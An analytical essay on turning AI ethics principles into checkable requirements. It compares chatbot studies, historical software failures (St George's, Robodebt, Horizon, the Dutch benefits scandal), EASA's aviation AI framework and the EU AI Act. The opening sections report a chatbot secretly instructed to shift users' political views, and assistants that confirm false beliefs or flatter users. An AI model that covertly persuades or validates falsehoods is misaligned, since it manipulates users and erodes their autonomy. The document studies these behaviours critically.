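Researchers paid people to take part in these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied chatbot persuasion during everyday use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.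 Some of the other participants used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The open conversation changed support for a basic income by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed it by about 1 point, which could have been chance, although a more sensitive scale detected a small effect. The chatbot had few chances to persuade, because it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never came across it. The group trusted the chatbot as much as other users did and used it about as much, but was slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it. A company might achieve more by retraining its model for persuasion instead of only changing its instructions.

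These results are reassuring about the size of the danger, but they also show that a test of independence could easily measure the wrong thing. A tester who set a limit on how far a chatbot may change people's opinions would have failed the open argument and passed the secret campaign. Yet people can exercise autonomy by changing their minds after an open argument, whereas the campaign tried to change their minds without their knowledge. Testers therefore have to look at how a chatbot tries to influence people as well as how far it succeeds. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect hidden campaigns by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and watching for a political shift in its answers.

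### Putting a number on human agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure directly whether AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own lives. They tested 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. In each of 3,000 tests, one language model simulated the user and another scored the reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

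One simulated student asked for help with a statistics problem but did not want the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded with guiding questions and scored 10, while the older Claude 3 Haiku explained everything and scored 0. In the tests on values, users said they cared more about something odd, such as palindromes, than money. A model lost points if it steered them back towards money. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst on the tests on values.

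People could reasonably disagree with the marking. An experienced user may prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question, and someone who pays for a companion app wants it to agree to a relationship. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such objections and advise against treating the score as an objective measure or something to maximise. As with fairness, choosing a measure of autonomy involves taking a position on what autonomy means.

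Tests with simulated users also can't show what happens to real ones. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting in ways that do not fit their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, or write every message in a courtship for the user to copy.

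Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had added the same kind of rating to GPT-4o's training.

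### Is a constitution a specification?

The leading developers now write autonomy into the documents that describe how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise relies more on explanations than on rules, though it keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and accepts that people will rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Anthropic also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation, a test that the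 secret campaign for or against a basic income clearly fails.

Neither document is a specification in the engineer's sense. The specification for the train doors defines exactly when the controller may send the release signal, so a single recorded signal can prove that the controller broke the rule. A tester cannot use "human agency" in the same way to determine which of two replies to a lonely user is correct. Avižienis and colleagues would also expect a specification to state how often a model may fail and under what conditions, which neither document does. The documents are more like a medical code of ethics. A hospital cannot turn respect for patients into a list of permitted sentences, but it can still discipline a doctor who bullies a patient into having surgery.

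Bloomfield and Rushby count it as a failure when a system departs from behaviour that people "implicitly" expect, so engineers can say that the GPT-4o update failed without pointing to a precise rule that it broke. But they also say that tolerating faults depends on well-defined requirements, because otherwise nobody can recognise an error in time. A guard that checked replies for respect for human agency would therefore need to be capable of judgement.

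Another difference is that Anthropic uses its constitution in training, so the text helps produce the behaviour it sets a standard for. If a model misreads a passage, a similar model rating its behaviour may make the same mistake. Researchers can guard against this by having people rate a sample too. When Sharma and colleagues did so, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level severity scale.

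Engineers can still write specifications under these headings, such as "If a user rejects a correct medical warning, the assistant shall repeat the warning in at least 990 of 1,000 test conversations." A tester can check this, and a team with many such rules would have caught more than OpenAI did in April 2025. But each rule covers only one situation, and someone must still decide when repeating a warning becomes nagging an adult who has already made a choice.

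### When the user is satisfied and the requirements are met

The GPT-4o update pleased its early users but broke a written rule that OpenAI had failed to test for. It therefore does not quite prove the claim, sometimes made by defenders of the principle, that a product can satisfy its users, meet every requirement and still violate their autonomy.

The secret campaign is a better example. Suppose a company instructed its chatbot to promote a policy that suited its business. The chatbot would violate users' autonomy by doing exactly what its owner specified. If users reacted as they did in the experiment, their trust and their use of the product would hardly change. Tests of accuracy, speed and security would show nothing wrong.

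Ordinary software has long manipulated people into choices they did not intend, through interfaces that designers call "dark patterns". The US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of letting customers join its Prime subscription with one or two clicks but making them get through four pages, six clicks and 15 options to cancel. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. A team could build such a cancellation process without a single defect. Engineers may object that proper validation would have rejected it, but the company that pays for the validation also profits when customers fail to cancel. The EU therefore banned manipulative interfaces on online platforms, and Europe's aviation regulator has begun to address attachment and manipulation in AI.

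The demand for independence thus applies to other software as well as AI. Sturgeon and colleagues make the same point about social media feeds, which keep people scrolling for longer than they meant to. But inspectors can find a dark pattern on a website by counting clicks, because somebody designed a fixed path through the site, whereas a chatbot adapts to each person.

Chatbot users may also want what harms them. Customers who are struggling to cancel a subscription know what they want, and they will tell a tester that the website is making it difficult. Some of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study could also have reported a problem, because they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had come to believe a conspiracy theory or another false story, and had acted on it, expressed no regret. Conversations like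 theirs got better ratings than average. To detect that kind of harm, a tester has to check whether the users' beliefs are true, or compare these users with similar people whom researchers have randomly assigned to a different chatbot.

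## Do the principles concern AI, or any automated decision?

Fairness and protection from manipulation turned out to matter for ordinary software as well as for AI. The other principles apply too, since all seven of the EU's requirements still make sense when we replace "AI" with "software". A payroll program should be accurate, keep salaries private, treat men and women alike and leave records that an auditor can examine. Someone should be able to stop it before it makes duplicate payments, and the electricity its servers use affects the environment. Only a few details matter much less for ordinary software. People already know that a payroll program isn't a person, and a programmer can usually explain one of its results by looking up the rule behind it.

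But a demand can make sense for ordinary software without ever having mattered there. We therefore need to know whether programs built without machine learning have caused the kinds of harm the principles describe. Three such programs led to official findings, and a fourth case involved a machine-learning model.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at this London medical school, wrote a program to save colleagues time in choosing which applicants to interview. He studied how the selectors chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs, according to a British Medical Journal editorial, *A Blot on the Profession* (1988). By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth.

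In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls a test from November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer. He asked William Evans, an administrator who was entering applications, to enter the same applicant once as a white man and once as a non-white woman. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. Galhotra and colleagues automated this kind of test three decades later.

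Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records that the school accepted the finding and changed its admissions procedures.

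The program reproduced the selectors' choices, as Franglen intended. Those choices were biased, so the school's best test result, a close match with them, was also a sign that the program had copied the bias. Other checks failed too. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep them confidential. The commission criticised the staff because many of them did not know what the program contained.

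Franglen wrote the program and adjusted it by hand to fit past decisions, though some later accounts say he "trained" it. Machine learning also fits programs to past decisions, so St George's is less clear-cut than the next two cases as an example of software unrelated to learning.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

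Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six months, truthfully reporting no income. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would therefore treat this person as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment.

LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that this broke the law because officials had to be satisfied that someone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual average cannot establish. The scheme also left people to prove that they did not owe the money. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it had collected more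 than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a royal commission, which is a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The software averaged people's incomes as its owners intended, so none of these findings depended on a programming error. The mistake was to assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight. One casual worker's payslips would have exposed this, so competent validation should have stopped the scheme. The designers of the train's door controller made the same kind of mistake when they assumed that a speed reading of zero meant the train was stationary.

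The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several are ordinary requirements engineering, such as having the benefits agency consult front-line staff when it designs a program and write any intended exemption of a group of people from checks into the technical specification. Others could have come from a list of AI principles. The commission recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of an automated decision and a plain explanation of how the process works, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider having a body audit automated decisions for fairness and bias.

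The commission did not limit these proposals to AI. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun observes that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system" but thinks the recommendations could still inform AI regulation. Chaney (2026), a member of Australia's parliament, complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that the government had still not created the legal framework the commission proposed.

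### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a company that is now part of Fujitsu, around September 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office could make the subpostmaster who ran it pay the difference. But faults in Horizon sometimes made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025) finds that some Fujitsu employees knew this could happen before the first branch used the system.

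In December 2019 the High Court found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, "was not remotely robust". *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) reports that the Post Office's own expert accepted strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. Fujitsu's internal records had contained evidence of these problems all along. In February 2006 an employee wrote that one fault had "been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks.

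Horizon therefore failed its specification, and even assurance on the narrow baseline should have revealed that. But the accounting errors sent people to prison only because the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters for theft and fraud on the basis that Horizon's figures must be right. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, puts the number of convictions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, an increase from about eight a year to more than 50. Thousands more people were held responsible for losses that had never happened.

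In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 people and dismissed three appeals in which Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution. The court held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and leaving defendants to show otherwise. The Post Office had also failed to disclose evidence that might have helped them. In May 2024, Parliament quashed far more convictions by statute.

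Subpostmasters had few ways to challenge Horizon's figures. They could not record a disputed amount in the system and had to phone a helpline instead. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and probably did so about once a day. Fujitsu kept no logs of such access before 2009. Horizon therefore lacked accountability even in the older, narrower sense that engineers use.

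A change in the law of evidence made things worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. According to the Ministry of Justice, courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The courts stopped requiring this basic assurance just as the Post Office began its prosecutions, and Fujitsu held most of the evidence to the contrary. In January 2025, the government asked for views on changing the presumption.

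### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The scandal that made Amsterdam so careful about Smart Check did involve machine learning. From April 2013 to July 2020 the Dutch tax office used a model to estimate which claims for childcare benefit were likely to contain errors or fraud. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the model learned which features of a claim to treat as warning signs, and gave high scores to people with low incomes. The scores also depended on whether a parent was a Dutch citizen, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). An official had to review each flagged claim, but Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the official received no explanation of the score.

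The model does not account for the whole scandal. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes Chermaine Leysner, who received a demand in 2012 to repay benefits going back to 2008. The model was not yet in use, so it cannot have selected her. Officials also penalised families on mere suspicion, which was a decision about how to use the scores. The tax office kept a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for that list, more than the €2.75 million fine over childcare benefits.

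Learning still played a part, because the model could single out poor families without anyone writing a rule to do so. Amnesty International argues that the model also reinforced existing bias by adapting to past results. The regulator considered the tax office's approach unlawful and discriminatory, which it would have been even if the model had met its specification and predicted errors well.

### Two compatible conclusions

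| Case | Source of the rules | Did the software meet its specification? | EU requirements violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| St George's | Fitted by hand to past decisions | Yes | Non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight |
| Robodebt | Written by people | Apparently yes | Human oversight, transparency, accountability, societal well-being |
| Horizon | Written by people | No | Technical robustness, transparency, accountability |
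| Dutch childcare benefits | Partly learned from data | Unclear | Non-discrimination, privacy, transparency, human oversight |

The three programs without machine learning violated six of the seven requirements between them, and the seventh, privacy, is not specific to AI either. One could conclude that the principles are not really about AI, and also that conventional assurance, as organisations practised it, lacked much of what the principles require.

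These positions answer different questions, though people sometimes present them as rivals. A duty can apply to all software and still be one that software engineers have neglected. They could only have neglected it for decades because it applied long before modern AI.

Engineers can object that hardly anyone applied serious assurance to these systems. Bloomfield and Rushby write that assurance is normally required only when a system's harms are serious enough that they must be rare, and organisations have usually had injury and death in mind. Nobody expected accounting software to send people to prison, so nobody demanded the kind of assurance case a railway signal would need. This is a fair defence of the methods, especially for Horizon and Robodebt, but it is weaker for St George's, where Franglen measured the program's performance and a committee approved it. Those checks failed because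 nobody involved treated discrimination as a fault.

"Automated decisions" describes the principles' subject better than "AI" or "decisions" does. People made similar mistakes before computers were involved. The selectors at St George's discriminated without a program, and a clerk could average someone's income with a pencil. But a clerk who does this wrongs one claimant at a time, and a colleague may notice, whereas Robodebt applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people. People also trusted Horizon's figures more because they came from a computer. The definition in Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* also covers computer systems that only recommend a decision or gather some of the facts for it.

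European data protection law had already taken this approach, covering automated decisions whether or not the software learned its rules. A 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The General Data Protection Regulation replaced it in May 2018, 11 months before the EU guidelines appeared. Article 22 of the regulation covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as decisions that a contract requires, but the person can then usually give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

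The word "solely" weakens Article 22. The article would probably have covered St George's, where a computer could by itself refuse someone an interview. It would not have helped the subpostmasters, because people decided to prosecute them. The Dutch case falls in between, since an official reviewed each flagged claim without knowing why the model had flagged it. Dutch lawyers are still working out how to treat such systems. A document from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service, records that the state's lawyer thought it likely that automated risk selection could count as an automated decision, but found the law unsettled.

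### What AI still changes

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI introduces "entirely new hazards" because it replaces people in work that used to require human perception, language and judgement. When it fails, it can damage people's wellbeing and relationships, and society at large. Much simpler software already did this kind of damage in the three older cases, including Horizon, which ruined marriages and livelihoods by adding up cash incorrectly.

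Their argument is stronger as a claim about how much work organisations can now automate. Franglen's program could use only what staff had entered in a few fields, so people still had to read the applicants' personal statements and interview them. A language model can read the statement and conduct the interview. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that a system that uses ordinary language becomes more deeply embedded in its social surroundings than its designers may expect. People might ask such a system for personal advice, which subpostmasters would not have sought from Horizon, the software they used to run their branches.

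Purpose is another difference. The Post Office could list what Horizon was for, such as selling stamps, paying pensions and balancing the books, and engineers could look for hazards in each use. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may ask for a diagnosis or a love letter. The duties not to deceive or discriminate stay the same, but a hazard analysis of the chatbot can cover only some of the situations in which they apply.

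AI also weakens some of the remedies. Collier exposed the bias at St George's by changing two entries on a screen, but that would rarely be enough to expose bias in a language model. The royal commission's proposal to let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms would have worked well for Robodebt, because a lawyer who read the averaging rule could have seen that it was unlawful. Examining a language model this way would tell a lawyer almost nothing, because the model is made up of billions of numbers.

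## What happens when regulators turn principles into checks?

Aviation is a better test than Robodebt or Horizon of what the principles add where assurance is already strong, because hardly anyone applied serious assurance to those two systems. Aviation engineers had some of the world's strictest software standards long before the EU guidelines appeared, and Europe's aviation regulator has since tried to turn the guidelines into rules that an inspector can check.

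### The framework for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation rules. In March 2024 it published 283 pages of guidance on machine learning. One annex adapts the EU expert group's assessment list to aviation, so we can trace individual questions from the list into draft rules. EASA's plan for these rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, starts with a general framework and then adapts the regulations for fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control. EASA published the draft framework, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025.

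EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by how much they do without people. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions automatically while people oversee them, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2, and has three main parts:

- AI assurance is the evidence that a system does its job safely in the conditions it was designed for. It includes evidence about the training data.
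- Human factors covers the pilot's or controller's role, including explanations, alerts, training and the means to override the system.
- Ethics-based assessment covers matters such as unfair bias, privacy, and the system's effects on the people who work with it.

EASA's reason for the first part is technical. Engineers can't fully describe learned behaviour by breaking requirements into smaller ones, so EASA also wants evidence about the data and training.

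### Learning assurance step by step

EASA calls its method for gathering this evidence learning assurance. One example in its guidance is a camera system that finds the runway and helps the pilot land. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The team states how accurately the system must locate the runway. It also defines the operational design domain, for example daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility.
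2. It collects and labels images, checks the labels, and shows that the images represent the whole domain. It keeps separate sets for training, for comparing versions and for the final test.
3. It chooses a type of network, a training method and a measure of success, and records these choices.
4. It trains the network.
5. It tests the trained network on images that played no part in training, estimates how well it will do on others, and checks that small changes to an image don't upset the answer.
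6. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may mean compressing it or rounding its numbers.
7. It tests the network again on that computer, because the conversion may have changed some answers.
8. Independent reviewers check the data and the training, and the team tests the finished system against the requirements from the first step.

EASA's process follows the usual V-model twice, first to train and check the network and then to install and check it, so engineers draw it as a W.

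In the fifth step, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains, EASA expects a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new images. The simplest such limit comes from a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. If a team tests a finished network on n images, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If the network fails on 100 of 10,000 images, the observed rate is 1%. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate is at most about 2.2%. Reducing that margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million images. The formula also assumes that the team drew the images independently from the same mix of conditions the aircraft will meet, which is why EASA emphasizes the data so much.

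To show that the data has no gaps, a team can divide the domain into boxes and count the images in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) names this as one of the approaches EASA suggests, and describes how it becomes difficult when a domain has many dimensions. Six conditions, such as distance, angle and visibility, with ten ranges each, produce a million boxes, so twenty images per box would require 20 million images. The pairwise testing that Ahuja and colleagues borrowed from software engineering would need to cover only 1,500 pairs of ranges, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide.

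EASA's check counts boxes, which can expose missing tests for a neural network. Code coverage serves this purpose in conventional software but can't do so for a neural network.

The result still falls short of what aviation demands of its most critical software. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone news site 120magl, reports that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. EASA confirmed both kinds of limit in *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article from Halldale, and said the limit on criticality was an initial one. That limit is consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that testing alone can establish little.

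### Old practice and new matter

The table compares the framework with what aviation engineers were already doing.

| Part of the framework | Older aviation practice | New matter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and assurance levels | Severity classes, with stricter methods for worse failures | Hazards specific to AI |
| Data management | Quality rules for navigation databases | Proof that examples represent the operating conditions |
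| Training and model verification | Tests based on requirements, and code coverage | Limits on error with new inputs, and checks of stability |
| Human factors | Cockpit design rules and crew training | Explanations of learned outputs, and tasks shared with a machine |
| Loss of skill | Manual flying practice | Little |
| Environmental impact | Limits on noise and emissions | The impact of the AI itself |
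| Unfair bias | None in software assurance | The whole objective |
| Attachment, addiction and manipulation | None | The whole objective |
| Social acceptability | None in software assurance | The whole objective |

The first three rows mostly contain the new evidence that learned components need. The last three contain new properties, all from the ethics-based assessment. That assessment has shrunk as EASA has worked on it. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by EASA representative Waller, shows the agency moving over-reliance on AI into human factors, and some questions about how people interact with AI into explainability. Engineers in those fields already had methods for handling these issues.

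The rule on unfair bias adds more for some systems than for others. If speech recognition in a control tower misheard one accent more often than others, an ordinary safety assessment should find the fault, because a misheard altitude can cause a collision. But if a rostering program gave women the least popular shifts, a safety assessment would not count that as a fault, because flights would be just as safe.

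Aviation professionals worry about more than accidents. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* describes an EASA survey of 231 of them, most of them senior. Only 6% of their reasons for not accepting AI concerned aviation safety. Harm to users accounted for 28%, and the use of their data for 11%. Another 30% concerned the AI system itself, which probably includes doubts about whether it works.

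The rule on attachment is the one most clearly derived from the principles. The EU expert group's assessment list includes questions about whether a system could create attachment, stimulate addictive behaviour or manipulate its users. EASA adapted the list for aviation, and the proposed rule would require developers to ensure that a Level 2 system "bears no risk" of any of the three. Aviation engineers would probably not have written this rule without the list.

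It is also hard to see how anyone could prove compliance. The proposed wording allows no risk of attachment, whereas aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flying hours. If a developer tried a talking cockpit assistant on 300 pilots and none became attached, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A developer could measure something narrower, such as whether pilots accept more wrong advice from a friendly voice than from a plain display. But someone must first decide that this is what attachment means and how much of it to allow.

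Perhaps few developers will face the question soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 systems before 2035.

### What happened to the proposal?

Pilots and companies had until March 2026 to comment. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority", and warned against any rule that could be read as giving AI even limited authority. This position conflicts with Level 2, which allows a system to act automatically under supervision. The association also wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else on board, and considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow their processing. Applied strictly, that last criterion would rule out most neural networks, however well a team did its learning assurance.

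Its other demands are more about labor than software. It says airlines and manufacturers should use pilots' data only with the pilots' collective consent, and should pay them for the data's commercial value. A certification engineer can confirm that such an agreement exists but cannot judge whether the price is fair.

The aviation journalist Matt Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 EASA had published neither its responses nor its second proposal, which was due that year. EASA had meanwhile released draft guidance on Level 3 systems, whose users may not be present, and asked for comments by 12 August.

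### How the AI Act translated the seven requirements

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam marking and the safety components of products among its examples of high-risk systems. Most other systems have few requirements or none.

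The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people, so the Act would not have covered Robodebt or Horizon. The principles make sense for any automated decision, but legislators made them binding mainly for AI.

| 2019 requirement | Duty for high-risk systems | What dropped out, moved or became voluntary |
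|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Manipulation falls under a separate ban, which requires significant harm |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Very little |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality and relevance (Article 10) | Privacy stays mostly with data protection law |
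| Transparency | Technical documentation, logs and instructions for use (Articles 11 to 13) | People affected get a narrower right to an explanation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of the data for bias (Article 10); accessibility | Stakeholder participation is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost none | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Logs, documentation and quality management | Compensation depends on other laws |

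The bank's credit model shows how these duties work together. The supplier would have to identify foreseeable risks to applicants, examine the training data for bias, document the model and build in logging of its operation. The supplier would also give the bank instructions that state how accurate the model is and when not to rely on it. The bank would assign competent people to oversee the model. The applicant who was refused in May and complained in September would have a much better chance of finding out what had happened.

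But the supplier would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and the Act does not limit how many good applicants a model may reject. It also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. That removes one obstacle to fairness testing but does not settle which measure of fairness to use.

The duty on oversight is similarly limited. Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Awareness did little to help the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. EASA states more plainly that having a person in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

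Redress was weakened the most when regulators turned principles into checks. Under the EU's AI Act, people can complain to a regulator, and those affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation, but the Act does not entitle anyone to compensation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A revised product liability directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination alone.

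### Which rules apply now?

The first eight bans, including those on harmful manipulation and social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Since August 2026, developers have had to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The supplier of the dental practice's telephone assistant must therefore build in a sentence telling callers that it is an AI system, which the supplier would not have added by following any quality model.

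The main duties for high-risk systems were also due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, where national governments vote, approved the amendments in June. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A ninth ban, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, is among the rules that THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) dates to 2 December 2026. So in December 2026 the bank can still use its model without meeting any of the duties in the table.

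The amendments also removed machinery from the directly applicable rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a warehouse forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, gives no warning, and keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to write safeguards for such machines into the separate machinery regulation. Aviation is treated similarly. Those who write aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but the requirements do not apply to aircraft directly.

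The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The programme includes separate standards on risk management, on bias, and on logging, transparency and human oversight. The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to go out for public comment, and BSI has since published the British edition. In October 2025 the standards bodies shortened their procedures, hoping to finish the most delayed drafts by the end of 2026.

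After a standard is published, the Commission must still list it in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it are legally presumed to have met the matching duties.

### Fundamental rights in product safety law

The Act's structure comes from a system the EU has used since the 1980s for products such as toys, lifts and machinery. Legislators set broad requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. Manufacturers then show that they comply and put a CE mark on the product. For most high-risk uses of AI outside regulated products, including credit scoring, developers assess their own compliance.

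Under Article 9, developers must look for foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The inclusion of fundamental rights is new in law, and it means that a manufacturer must consider unlawful discrimination as well as physical hazards such as electric shock before selling a product. Safety engineers could always have included discrimination in their list of losses, since methods such as STPA accept any loss that stakeholders name, but now the law requires it. Developers must also consider harm to the rejected applicants, even though those applicants have no contract with the supplier.

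Rights are harder to fit into this system than physical hazards. A standard can protect everyone who touches a kettle by setting a maximum temperature for its handle. But whether a lender has discriminated depends partly on its reasons, the alternatives it had, and which applicants a judge decides to compare, so the same model with the same error rates could be lawful for one lender and unlawful for another.

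The Act partly allows for this by giving some users duties too. Public bodies, and companies that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. They know which people it will affect, which the developer may not. But they must only carry out the assessment and notify the authorities, and the Act sets no threshold for abandoning the system.

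### Can standards bodies decide such questions?

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that standards bodies would do much of the Act's real rule-making. These are private organisations whose members come largely from industry, and they have little experience of fundamental rights. If a committee decides how large a gap between men and women is tolerable, it makes a political decision in which voters and their representatives have no say. Consumer and worker groups can attend, but few can afford to send experts to years of meetings.

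The trade union leaders Ståhl and Romani add that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Manufacturers of AI machinery can follow the Act's standards during the transition, but workers can't require them to. If legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component", the high-risk rules might not cover a braking system like the forklift's.

Defenders of the system reply that following the standards is voluntary and that a company may prove compliance in another way. The Commission can also refuse to list a standard, and can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. A CE mark is no defence against a discrimination claim. The EU's highest court has also reduced the secrecy, ruling in 2024 that the public interest required free access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety.

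A standard on bias could also omit a limit and instead require developers to name the groups they compared, state their measure of fairness, explain the choice and publish the result. A committee of engineers is qualified to write those requirements.

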